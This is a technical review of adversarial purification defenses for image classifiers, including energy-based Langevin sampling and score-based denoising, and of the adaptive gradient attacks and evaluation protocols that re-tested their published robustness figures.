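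Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, took such steps without training an energy network. Their defense, MALADE, uses an autoencoder r that learns to remove Gaussian noise of variance σ². For small σ, the correction it makes is proportional to the gradient that Langevin dynamics needs:

r(x) − x ≈ σ² · ∇log p(x)

MagNet's autoencoder also learned from noisy images, but MagNet applied it once, while MALADE takes repeated small steps and adds noise each time.

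Moving an image towards more probable ones can lead to the wrong class. In one example, the classifier labelled an attacked 6 as an 8, and ordinary Langevin steps removed the traces of the 8 but turned the digit into a 5. MALADE therefore adds the classifier's loss on the denoised image to the autoencoder's training loss, which favours corrections towards the right class. The supporting theorem assumes that the classifier's outputs match the true class probabilities, which they don't for an adversarial example.

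Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the number of steps for each dataset, using up to 25 steps in their example of the 6. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, an ordinary classifier with MALADE had 94.2% accuracy under PGD, 84.7% under BPDA and 82.5% under BPDA with EOT. The sparse EAD attack, which had also beaten MagNet, reduced accuracy to 31.0%.

Even the BPDA figures may be too high. With ε = 0.4, MALADE with an adversarially trained classifier was 80.7% accurate under a direct attack using BPDA and EOT, but only 71.4% accurate on adversarial examples that the same method had produced against MALADE with the ordinary classifier. As with Defense-GAN, this suggests that the direct attack missed many adversarial examples.

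On CIFAR-10, 100-step PGD at ε = 8/255 was enough to reduce MALADE's accuracy to 0.48%, compared with zero for the unprotected classifier. This figure comes from the original paper, and Hill and colleagues later repeated it in their comparison of defenses. Adding MALADE to an adversarially trained classifier raised accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%.

### IGEBM and JEM: ten steps on a learned energy

Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, trained the energy network itself by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of images that the model generates with Langevin steps. Their model, IGEBM, learns a separate density for each class, each with its own unknown normalizing constant Z. Classifying an image by comparing these densities would require the constants, although sampling doesn't. IGEBM labeled only about half of the clean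 CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, avoided this problem by getting the energy from an ordinary classifier. If f(x)[y] is the logit for class y, their joint energy-based model (JEM) defines

p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z and U(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y])

All classes now share one Z, which cancels when the model computes class probabilities. The energy uses information that a classifier normally does not use. For example, logits of (5, 1) and (2, −2) both give the first class a probability of 98.2%. Their energies are −5.02 and −2.02, so the first image is about 20 times more probable. JEM learns both parts together by adding energy-based training to the usual classification loss. Its natural accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard network of the same family.

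Models regularly diverged during training, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart them. Their sampler also multiplied the gradient by 1, and at that step size the exact Langevin update adds noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. They used 0.01 instead, so the steps were close to plain gradient descent on the energy.

Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM with 0, 1 and 10 purification steps on 300 CIFAR-10 images. Their PGD attack differentiated through the sampler and averaged over five random runs. Robustness improved with more steps but stayed below that of adversarial training for many perturbation sizes. PGD was more effective than two gradient-free attacks, and the researchers took this as evidence that the sampler was not masking gradients. They also attacked IGEBM with 10 steps and found it more robust than JEM for ℓ∞ budgets above about 12/255, although IGEBM had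 poor accuracy on clean images.

Hill and colleagues later attacked only the classifiers, with PGD at ε = 8/255, and then ran 10 Langevin steps on the resulting images. They included their own small energy network in front of an ordinary classifier.

| Model | Natural, no steps | PGD, no steps | Natural, 10 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGEBM | 47.1% | 32.2% | 48.9% | 36.7% |
| JEM | 92.8% | 9.3% | 90.9% | 12.6% |
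| Small energy network, ordinary classifier | 95.3% | 0.0% | 95.9% | 0.01% |

Ten steps added only three to five percentage points to IGEBM and JEM, and almost nothing to the ordinary classifier. Most of the robustness of IGEBM and JEM therefore came from their training, not from purification. IGEBM may have gained little partly because it confines its samples to a ball around the input. Hill and colleagues argue that this preserves part of the perturbation however long the sampler runs.

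These results seem to contradict a test in the JEM paper, where adversarial examples made without purification transferred poorly to the versions with 1 and 10 steps. The results probably differ because Grathwohl and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier, while Hill and colleagues let PGD use the whole budget. A slight correction undoes examples with such minimal perturbations, as in the first attack on Defense-GAN.

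They also found that their simple attack was as strong as, or much stronger than, the original attacks through the sampler. They suspect that the original attacks' gradients were less useful because differentiating a Langevin step requires second derivatives. This is possible even though PGD beat the gradient-free attacks on JEM, because gradients can be good enough to beat weak attacks and still miss many adversarial examples. Hill and colleagues did not try BPDA with EOT on either model, because sampling from such large networks took too much computation. With their own small network, up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness under that attack, so they turned to runs of more than 1,000 steps.

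### Adding noise, then following a learned score

Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, tried to keep the runs short by training a better guide. A purifier uses only the gradient of the log-density, called the score. Energy-based training learns the energy, and the score is a by-product that can be inaccurate even where the energy is nearly right. Denoising score matching trains a network s to output the score directly. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image x and minimizes

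‖x̃ + σ² · s(x̃) − x‖² / (2σ⁴), where x̃ is the noisy image

The network learns which correction would restore the original. If a noisy pixel is 0.60, σ is 0.25 and the network outputs −1.6, the restored value is 0.60 − 0.0625 × 1.6 = 0.50. Training needs no Langevin sampling and covers many noise levels.

Their defense, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), adds noise with σ = 0.25 to the input once and then takes up to ten steps

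xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ₋₁ · s(xₜ₋₁)

without further noise. It chooses each step size α by checking how quickly the score changes nearby. The whole procedure runs ten times with different initial noise, and the defense averages the classifier's ten outputs.

The initial noise is meant to mask the perturbation and to produce the kind of noisy image that the score network was trained on. At each pixel, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attack budget of 8/255. But a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, while the noise along that direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.25. The perturbation as a whole therefore stands out from the noise, even though the noise hides it at any one pixel.

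Yoon and colleagues measured how the noise level affected accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Initial noise σ | Natural accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.4% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.25 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.40 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |

Noise of 0.10 was enough against an attacker who ignored the purifier, but defending against the adaptive attack required much more noise, which lowered natural accuracy by several points. Extending the attack from 40 to 100 iterations reduced robust accuracy from 70.0% to 69.71%, the paper's main result. On CIFAR-100, the defense scored 39.7% under BPDA.

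Without the initial noise, the defense had 76.9% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, which uses no gradients. Such a gap is a common warning sign that the gradient-based attack overstates robustness. With the noise, SPSA was the weaker attack, with accuracy at 80.8% compared with 69.7% under BPDA with EOT. This is only weakly reassuring, because the defense's randomness also makes it harder for SPSA to estimate slopes.

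Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, object to the update itself because it searches for points where the score is zero, which can be saddle points of the density or result from errors in the score network. Their alternative adds noise to a candidate image, measures how far the denoised result is from the candidate, and searches near the input for an image where this error is small on average. The search favors flat minima because errors in the network can create sharp ones. The noise samples are fixed and the attacker knows them, so the defense can't benefit from unpredictable noise.

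### Do test-time defenses improve on the classifier beneath them?

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined ADP and eight other defenses that run an iterative computation for each input. Seven of the nine purify the image, and the other two adjust the network or its internal activations. Croce and colleagues designed an attack for each defense, in which the attacker knew all the weights but not the random draws. They then compared the accuracy under attack with that of the same classifier without the defense.

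They considered BPDA unnecessary for ADP because every purification step is a forward pass through a differentiable network. They backpropagated through everything in the purifier except its step-size calculation, and leaving that out made no difference. They used ten steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and averaged each gradient over 200 random runs. Accuracy on 1,000 images was 33.7%, compared with the published 69.71%. The better gradients probably mattered more than the extra averaging, because Yoon and colleagues had found that going from 15 to 50 runs lowered accuracy under BPDA by only 2.4 points.

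The table gives results for all seven purifiers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last column shows how many times longer classification took with the defense.

| What the purifier changes the image to achieve | Published | Re-evaluated | Classifier alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher probability under a score network (ADP) | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Agreement between predictions on two altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
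| A "clean" verdict from a jointly trained discriminator | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| A "clean" verdict from a separately trained discriminator | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Consistent features across altered copies | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Higher loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| More confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

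Five of the nine defenses, including one that adjusts the network, protected a classifier that was already adversarially robust. None improved on it, and four made it worse, three of them by two points or less. The safest reading is that these five defenses added nothing. The other four defenses protected classifiers with little or no robustness. Three of them added about four to six points, and ADP added almost 34.

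Croce and colleagues conclude that none of the nine defenses significantly improves on static ones, meaning networks that stay fixed at test time. This holds for ADP when it is compared with adversarially trained networks, which were already well above its 33.7%. But ADP made its own classifier considerably more robust, and purification accounted for all of its remaining accuracy.

The published figures were too high for different reasons. Some researchers had run AutoAttack on the unprotected classifier and passed the results to the defense. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, so with a robust classifier, most of the images the defense received were clean. The defense that compares features across altered copies had 67.0% accuracy under this test. Its accuracy was 63.9% when the test kept the perturbations with the highest loss, even if they hadn't fooled the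 classifier.

In other cases, the identity function was too crude a substitute for a long purification process. To attack the defense that compares predictions on two altered copies, Croce and colleagues averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate and final images. With 1,000 iterations, this attack reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

The defense in the table's last row could hardly have worked even in principle. It changes the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts, so that label almost never changes. The extra confidence flattens the loss, which hinders attacks that rely on it. RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted label, gave 66.6% with and without the defense.

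## Long-run Langevin sampling with a convergent energy-based model

Hill and colleagues ran 1,500 Langevin steps in their defense, far more than earlier energy-based purifiers used. A longer run removes more of the perturbation, but the classifier can use the result only if the image still shows the same object. With most energy-based models, the image soon stopped showing that object, so they first had to change how they trained the model.

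### Why long runs used to spoil the image

*On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to training. In theory, each training update should use images generated from the model's steady state, the distribution that the Langevin chain settles into after enough steps. But there is time for only a few hundred steps per update, so the images usually come from much earlier in the chain.

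A model can still learn to generate realistic images this way. After 100 sampling steps from random noise, the samples looked like photographs. But when Nijkamp and colleagues kept the sampler running, the images became oversaturated and their energy fell far below that of real images. They found the same defect in every earlier model of this type that they examined. Such a model gives most of its probability to images that look nothing like its training data.

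This happens because training compares the generated images with real ones only at the end of the short run. If the average distance from a noise image to a real one is 40 and each run has 100 steps, training only has to make the energy steep enough to move an image by 0.4 per step. Nothing makes the slope level off once the image looks realistic, so step 101 moves it another 0.4 in much the same direction. Doubling the run to 200 steps doesn't help, because training halves the slope and the sampler again reaches realistic images only at the end of the run.

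Nijkamp and colleagues avoided this by adding enough noise at each step that the energy gradient had to balance it. They also kept a bank of 10,000 generated images and continued each chain from where the last update had left it. With the bank, 500 steps per update were enough, compared with about 20,000 when chains started from fresh noise. With a bank but too little noise, the sampler behaved like plain gradient descent and easily found images with lower energy than the real ones, and training then flattened the energy until it was almost constant.

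The last ingredient was the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Nijkamp and colleagues found that Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients, seemed to prevent the model from learning a realistic steady state, while plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not. Hill and colleagues used both, starting with Adam for 50,000 batches. The model then produced realistic short-run samples, but its long-run samples were very unrealistic. They switched to SGD with a low learning rate for another 100,000 batches, during which the short-run samples barely changed and the long-run samples gradually came to resemble them.

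Switching from Adam to SGD probably works because it slows the weight changes. SGD's steps shrink with the gradients, whereas Adam's stay close to a fixed size even when the gradients are small. The images in the bank come from earlier versions of the network, so they represent the current model well only if the weights have hardly changed. In that case, many short runs from the bank add up to one long run of almost the same model.

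In *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI*, a separate group, Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2023), reused this recipe to train five energy-based models with different numbers of Langevin steps per update, switching from Adam to SGD halfway through. When the model purifying the images had been trained with more steps, the classifier was more robust and its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. The computation needed for sampling limits how many steps researchers can use, so Crum and colleagues are interested in future quantum computers that might sample faster.

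### Erasing the perturbation but keeping the class

Long runs are useful because Langevin sampling is memoryless. After enough steps, the chain's output no longer depends on the starting image, so the sampler is guaranteed to eventually erase any adversarial perturbation.

Running the chain until it fully mixes erases the original image along with the attack. A chain started from a photograph of a cat would end at a random draw from the model's distribution, which is as likely to be a truck as a cat. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the classifier would then be right about 10% of the time, with or without an attack.

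The defense still works because real chains mix very slowly. An energy function for natural images has many low-energy basins separated by high barriers, and *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019) describes how chains from different starting points usually get trapped in different basins. A chain can explore its own basin thoroughly long before it escapes to another, which physicists call metastable behaviour. This makes it hard to draw varied samples, but Hill and colleagues use it for the defense. If each basin contains images of only one class, sampling within the basin removes the perturbation and preserves the label.

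The right number of steps therefore depends on how quickly the sampler removes the perturbation and how often it crosses into the basin of a different class. For example, it might remove 0.2% of a persistent perturbation per step and have a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing at each step.

| Steps | Perturbation left | Chance of having left the class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 1% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 14% |
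| 50,000 | practically none | 99% |

In this example, 100 steps have almost no effect and 50,000 erase the class, but a range in between is useful. This range exists only if the perturbation fades much faster than the class. It would disappear if the attacker found a perturbation that fades as slowly as the class, or one that pushes the image over a barrier at the start.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defense using Energy-Based Image Models* (2022), a dissertation by Hill's co-author Mitchell, reports how accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed with the number of Langevin steps. Under BPDA with EOT, there was almost no robustness up to 100 steps. Robustness then rose gradually and levelled off at about 2,000 steps, while natural accuracy declined. Hill and colleagues chose 1,500 steps to balance robustness, natural accuracy and computing time.

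The same network trained with Adam throughout never became a useful purifier. Its images turned oversaturated within a few hundred steps, and the classifier could no longer recognize them. Mitchell had a similar problem with a pretrained score network, using Langevin steps at its lowest noise level. Natural accuracy collapsed before any robustness appeared. (Yoon and colleagues' score-based defense differs in adding a large amount of noise first.)

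The energy model is trained without labels, so its basins may not match the classifier's classes. Hill and colleagues found that the two matched well enough in practice. They also found that adversarial images had only slightly higher energy than natural ones, so removing the perturbation takes many small steps.

### The chaos argument

Hill and colleagues offer a second explanation, from chaos theory. Take two almost identical images and run the sampler on both, with the same random noise at every step. If δ(t) is the difference between them after t steps, the Lyapunov exponent is

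λ = lim (1/t) · log( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| ), as t grows

for an infinitesimally small initial difference. A positive λ means that tiny differences grow exponentially, which is the usual definition of chaos. With λ = 0.01, for example, a small enough difference would grow about three million times larger over 1,500 steps. With λ = −0.01, it would shrink by the same factor.

To see which case applied, Hill and colleagues multiplied the noise in the Langevin update by a factor η and measured λ at different values of η. The exponent was zero when the noise was weak and became positive just below η = 1, the level they used for both training and defense. Long-run samples were realistic only in a narrow range around η = 1, with oversaturated images at lower values and noisy ones at higher values.

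They argue that the sampler's chaotic dynamics make BPDA ineffective. A small change to the perturbation causes a large, unpredictable change in the purified image, so the gradient from one attack step is of little use in the next.

The sampler can be both chaotic, magnifying small differences between starting images, and memoryless, erasing them. Chaos concerns two runs with the same noise, while memorylessness concerns the distribution of results over all possible noise. Two starting images can therefore lead to very different results for every noise sequence and still be equally likely to end up at any given image.

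Memorylessness supports the defense better than chaos does. If a classifier averages over the noise, its output depends only on the distribution of purified images, so memorylessness within a basin would make it robust. Chaos makes the output harder to attack with gradients, which is what Athalye and colleagues mean by obfuscated gradients, but it gives no reason to think that adversarial examples are absent.

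### Why one run is a poor test

Because the sampler T is random, f(T(x)) can give the same image different labels on different runs. Hill and colleagues therefore define the defended classifier as an average:

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ] ≈ (1/H) · Σₕ f(x̂ₕ), where x̂₁, …, x̂_H come from H independent runs on x

Here f returns logits, and the predicted class is the one with the highest average logit. The exact average F is a fixed function of the image, and a larger H approximates it more closely.

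Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up on some image by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. The averaged classifier is right, but a single run gets the label wrong 40% of the time. An attack that takes 50 steps and stops at the first wrong label will then almost certainly appear to succeed, even if its perturbations do nothing.

An evaluator who checks an image only once may also record it as safe when the attack has succeeded. If the attacker has pushed the average lead down to −0.5, the averaged classifier is wrong, but a single run still gives the right label 40% of the time.

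The chance of mislabelling the first image falls to 17% with 15 runs and to about 0.1% with 150. More runs also help with real images. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, re-tested the original energy network on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Natural accuracy rose from 70.0% with one run per image to 81.1% with 50.

### The attack protocol

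Hill and colleagues tested the defense with PGD steps of size 2/255 inside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using BPDA with EOT to obtain the gradients. For each test image, the procedure was as follows:

1. Classify the clean image with 150 purification runs. If the label is wrong, count the image as an error and stop.
2. Start from a random point within the budget.
3. Purify the current image 15 times, average the logits and compute the loss. Average the loss gradients at the 15 purified images, and use the result as the gradient for the unpurified image.
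4. If the average of the 15 runs gives a wrong label, purify the image 150 more times. If the label is still wrong, the attack has succeeded.
5. Otherwise take a PGD step and repeat, for 50 steps in total.

They ran the attack from five random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. The two-stage check saves computing time because most steps need only 15 runs, and it rejects most of the false successes that 15 runs alone would produce. A few probably remain, since a borderline image may go through the 150-run check many times. These false successes would make the defense look slightly weaker than it is.

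One pass over the 10,000 test images took about two and a half days on four graphics cards. This was possible only because the energy network was small, with fewer than 700,000 parameters. Sampling from it was 20 to 30 times faster than sampling from IGEBM or JEM.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hill and colleagues first repeated their ten-step comparison of the three energy-based models, this time using 1,500 Langevin steps. They again used PGD to attack only the classifier, and they tested IGEBM and JEM on 1,000 images.

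| Model, 1,500 steps | Natural accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent model, ordinary classifier | 84.1% | 78.9% |
| IGEBM | 48.7% | 37.5% |
| JEM | 75.5% | 23.8% |

With the convergent model, accuracy rose from almost zero at ten steps to 78.9%. IGEBM's accuracy hardly changed between ten and 1,500 steps. JEM's accuracy under attack rose by 11 points, but its natural accuracy fell by 15. Hill and colleagues blame non-convergent training, since long runs of both older models produce oversaturated images. They suggest the same models might defend well after convergent training.

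The convergent defense had an accuracy of 54.9% under BPDA with EOT. This adaptive attack fooled it on about a third of the images it had classified correctly, compared with only about one in sixteen for the attack on the classifier alone. The table compares the result with adversarial training of the time, again at ε = 8/255.

| Defense | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
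| Long-run Langevin sampling | 84.1% | 54.9% | BPDA with EOT |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% | PGD |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | PGD |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 62.5% | PGD |

This accuracy was remarkable for a purifier in front of an ordinary classifier. PixelDefend had kept 9% accuracy under BPDA, and MALADE less than 1% under PGD. But the attacks in the last column differ. PGD used the exact gradients of the adversarially trained networks, while the attack on the Langevin defense used an approximation.

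Hill and colleagues also tested whether their attack would do better with more compute. They raised the number of replicates to 20 and extended the attack to 1,000 steps on a sample of 1,000 images. Most successes still came within the first 50 steps. A few more came over the next several hundred, and they attributed some of these to chance. The benefit of extra replicates levelled off between 20 and 30. These checks are good evidence that this attack was close to its limit, but they can't show whether better gradients would have found more adversarial examples.

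### Other datasets and perturbations

Hill and colleagues used the same settings on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Dataset | Langevin, natural | Langevin, robust | Adversarial training, natural | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92.2% | 67.6% | 89.6% | 50.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 26.1% | 59.6% | 25.5% |

On SVHN, the Langevin defense had higher natural accuracy and robustness than adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, it was equally robust, but its natural accuracy was eight points lower. The CIFAR-100 result fits the metastability argument, since many of the 100 classes differ only in details and a chain can move from one to another without crossing a high barrier. Hill and colleagues likewise thought that a sampler that changed the image's appearance less would help where precise details matter.

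On CIFAR-10, the Langevin defense was much more robust than standard adversarial training against medium and large ℓ2 perturbations, and it also beat adversarial training with extra unlabelled images. Both of those models were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, which Hill and colleagues give as a likely reason for the gap. These results don't show how the defense would compare with a network trained against ℓ2 attacks.

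### What the defense costs

On one graphics card, 1,500 steps took 13 seconds for a batch of 100 images. At that rate, the 150 runs that the defense uses for a single image take about 20 seconds. Mitchell notes that one run takes about as long as 50 PGD steps against the classifier. Each of those steps requires at least one pass through the classifier, so the defense makes classification at least 7,500 times slower. The slowest test-time defense that Croce and colleagues examined made it 518 times slower.

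The runs are independent, so a defender with enough hardware can do them in parallel. Using fewer runs would reduce computation but make predictions less stable. Training the classifier takes less computation than adversarial training.

### Scaling up with shorter-lived chains

The original energy network was too small for large photographs, and its training method didn't scale well. The chains in the image bank never restarted, so the bank couldn't represent a dataset as varied as ImageNet, and the quality of its images soon declined.

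Mitchell's dissertation describes a successor, the "midrun" model, which has to remain stable only for about as long as the defense runs. The first model produced stable images for 100,000 steps or more, although the defense used only 1,500. After each training update of roughly 100 steps, each image in the bank has a 5% chance of being replaced by a fresh one from a pretrained GAN. A chain therefore lasts about 2,000 steps on average, and lowering the learning rate late in training keeps the model nearly constant over that time.

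On CIFAR-10, the midrun model had 86.6% natural accuracy and 56.7% robust accuracy under BPDA with EOT, both slightly higher than the original's. On ImageNet at 224×224 pixels, with only 200 steps and a smaller budget of 2/255, it had 68.4% natural accuracy and 41.8% robust accuracy. Two adversarially trained networks at the same budget had higher robust accuracy (43.4%) but lower natural accuracy (60.9% and 64.4%).

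Mitchell repeated the ImageNet test on 1,600 images, with more replicates and 200 attack steps instead of 50, and described the result as consistent. Robust accuracy fell by nearly four points, to 38%. The drop is about three times the sampling error, so the stronger attack probably found additional adversarial examples.

Mitchell also tested whether a purifier can protect a classifier for a different dataset by putting the ImageNet model in front of a classifier for 104 kinds of flower. Natural accuracy was 82.1%, and accuracy under BPDA was 51.9%. An adversarially trained network would have needed new training for this task.

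### The claim and the missing gradients

Hill and colleagues concluded that they had solved a long-standing open problem, how to secure a naturally trained classifier after training. Their Langevin defense did not require retraining the classifier. Mitchell explains that transformations strong enough to remove a perturbation, such as heavy noise, usually also confuse an ordinary classifier, so designers retrain the classifier on transformed images. Mitchell sees this retraining as similar to adversarial training, with the transformation in place of the attack.

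The claim rested on two attacks, and neither took account of how the purified image depends on the input. PGD on the classifier ignored the sampler completely. BPDA ran the sampler but computed gradients as if every change to the input reached the classifier unaltered. In reality, the sampler removes some changes quickly and others slowly, and an attacker would want to concentrate on the slow ones. The derivative of a single Langevin step contains this information:

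∂xₖ₊₁/∂xₖ = I − (τ²/2) · ∇²U(xₖ)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²U is the matrix of the energy's second derivatives. The derivative of the whole run is the product of 1,500 such matrices. Backpropagating through that many steps in the ordinary way takes far more memory than a graphics card has, and Hill and colleagues didn't attempt it.

Using the exact gradient wouldn't have helped with their network. The network used leaky ReLU activations, which are straight lines with a kink at zero, so its energy consists of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero. Every matrix in the product is then the identity, so the exact gradient equals the BPDA gradient, as Du and colleagues point out.

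The sampler still alters the perturbation, even though its derivative doesn't show this. Take the earlier one-pixel example, in which the energy is a smooth curve and each step removes 2% of the shift. If we replace the curve with many short straight segments, the sampler behaves almost as before over any noticeable distance. But the derivative of each step is now exactly 1 instead of 0.98, because the slope changes only at the joints between segments. An attacker who differentiates this sampler therefore learns nothing about which changes survive.

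The 54.9% therefore measures the defense's accuracy against an attacker who lacks that information. When Du and colleagues retrained the energy network with smooth activations and differentiated through all 1,500 steps, accuracy fell to 6.08%.

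## The 2026 exact-gradient attack on long-run sampling

In May 2026, Du and colleagues published the first exact-gradient attack on the long-run defense, which reduced its accuracy to 6.08%. Their paper compares this with the 54.9% from the original evaluation, but the two figures come from different energy networks. On the retrained, smooth network that they attacked, the older BPDA attack left accuracy at 49.8%, so exact gradients account for a drop from about 50% to 6%. Nobody has yet shown that the original network's accuracy would drop as far.

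Hill, one of the attack paper's three authors, is also the first author of the defense paper. Du and Hill both worked on the defense's successor, the midrun model of *EBM Life Cycle* (Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022). *EBM Life Cycle* states that adaptive attacks can break nearly all preprocessing defenses and names the energy-based defense as a notable exception. By fall 2025, the attack was part of Du's dissertation, *Robust Evaluation Framework On Adversarial Purification* (2025).

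### What BPDA leaves out

Backpropagation carries v_K, the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image, back through K = 1,500 Langevin steps. Each step multiplies it by I − (τ²/2)H, where H is the matrix of the energy's second derivatives at the image xₖ from which the step started. The gradient at the input image x₀ is therefore

v₀ = (I − (τ²/2) H(x₀)) · (I − (τ²/2) H(x₁)) · … · (I − (τ²/2) H(x_K₋₁)) · v_K

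BPDA replaces the whole product with the identity matrix, so v₀ = v_K. Each factor is very close to the identity, since τ²/2 is 0.00005 when τ = 0.01, but the small differences compound over 1,500 steps. The table shows what happens to a small shift in a direction where the energy has constant curvature, meaning its slope changes at a constant rate.

| Curvature | Factor per step | Size after 1,500 steps |
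|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1.0005 | 2.1 |

Where the curvature is positive, the surface forms a valley, and the sampler pulls shifted images back to the floor. Negative curvature forms a ridge, so two images that start close together can slide down opposite sides. The purifier nearly removes a perturbation in the first direction but doubles the size of one in the last direction.

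Suppose the classifier's loss rises by 10 per unit of change along the direction with curvature 100, and by 1 per unit along the direction with curvature −10. BPDA therefore treats the first direction as ten times more useful and puts most of the budget there. But after the sampler has run, a unit of change along the first direction raises the loss by only 0.005, compared with 2.1 along the second, so the second direction is about 400 times more useful. In a real energy function, the curvature varies along the path and the directions mix, so no table this simple applies, but the exact gradient accounts for both effects.

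The same error can occur by accident. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, derive the same matrix for any purifier that works by gradient descent, and they trace a common mistake to PyTorch, the usual software for training networks. By default, PyTorch returns gradients as plain numbers that a program cannot differentiate again. A purifier written this way still cleans images correctly, but the attacker's program treats every purification step as adding a constant, so it computes the BPDA gradient while appearing to differentiate through the whole purifier.

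Wesego and Rooshenas found this problem in the evaluation of CLIPure, which purifies images using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Its two versions had published accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Restoring the second derivatives reduced both to 0%. Averaging over more random runs would not have exposed the error, because every run would have lacked the same term.

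### How the exact gradient became affordable

Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every network layer, at every step, until it has computed the gradient. When Du and colleagues tried this on a 16 GB graphics card, a single CIFAR-10 image filled the card's memory somewhere beyond 150 steps.

The attack uses gradient checkpointing, a technique researchers had used for years to train very deep networks. The sampler first runs forwards, saving only the image and the noise at each step and discarding the energy network's intermediate results. The attack then works backwards through the saved images. For each one, it recomputes the Langevin step that followed, carries the gradient back across that step and frees the memory before loading the next image.

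At four bytes per colour value, 1,500 CIFAR-10 images and their noise take up about 37 MB, which fits easily in a computer's main memory. The graphics card needs to hold only one step at a time, so its memory use no longer depends on the length of the run. The attack needs only the product of H with one vector, which backpropagation gives directly, so it never writes out H, which would have more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image.

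Checkpointing introduces no approximation. Du and colleagues compared its gradients with ordinary ones on runs short enough for both methods, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million. Checkpointing roughly doubles the running time because the attack computes each step twice. One experiment on the energy-based defense took four and a half days on four workstations with three graphics cards each, or about 13 minutes per image. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take three months, so Du and colleagues attacked a fixed random sample of 510.

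### Separating the attack from the verdict

Hill and colleagues checked inside the attack loop whether each attempt had succeeded. Du and colleagues moved this check to a separate validation program, so their attack only produces and saves images. The validation program later purifies each saved image 50 times, averages the classifier's outputs and records whether the resulting label is correct.

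In an example that Du and colleagues plotted, the loss was much lower when the image was first misclassified than later in the attack, and it levelled off after about 20 of the 100 steps. They therefore validated the last image of each attack or, in attacks with adaptive step sizes, the misclassified image with the highest loss. The attacker gets only one candidate per photograph, so this protocol is easier for the defense to pass than that of Hill and colleagues, who counted an image as robust only if it withstood every step of five attempts.

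Validation takes 27 seconds per image, about a thirtieth of the time needed to rerun the attack, so researchers can vary the number of purification runs without repeating days of computation. They can also validate other people's adversarial images. When Du and colleagues did this for an earlier attack on diffusion purifiers, the attack looked considerably weaker.

To choose the number of runs, they purified attacked images repeatedly and compared the score of the correct class with that of the highest-scoring wrong class. The two score distributions overlapped on many images with one run, but were clearly separated on most with 50. Accuracy on unattacked images also improved. In two experiments on the same network and the same 510 images, natural accuracy rose from 72.2% with one run per image to 85.7% with 50 in one experiment, and from 75.9% to 84.5% in the other.

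Other evaluators have since adopted much of this routine. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a November paper on purifiers that protect AI agents on web-shop pages, also uses checkpointing for exact gradients, then rescores the finished images with 32 new draws of the noise. For three of its purifiers, the new scores were within 2.6 points of the old ones. Running the attack for longer had a larger effect, lowering one purifier's score by another 15 points.

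### Results on the smooth network

The energy network had the same structure as the original apart from its activation function. It protected an ordinary classifier that labelled 95.1% of the 510 images correctly without purification. Each attack took 100 steps and averaged its gradients over 20 purification runs. The table gives the accuracy that Du and colleagues measured with one and with 50 validation runs.

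| Attack | Budget | 1 run | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.88% | 84.51% |
| BPDA, fixed steps | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.14% | 49.80% |
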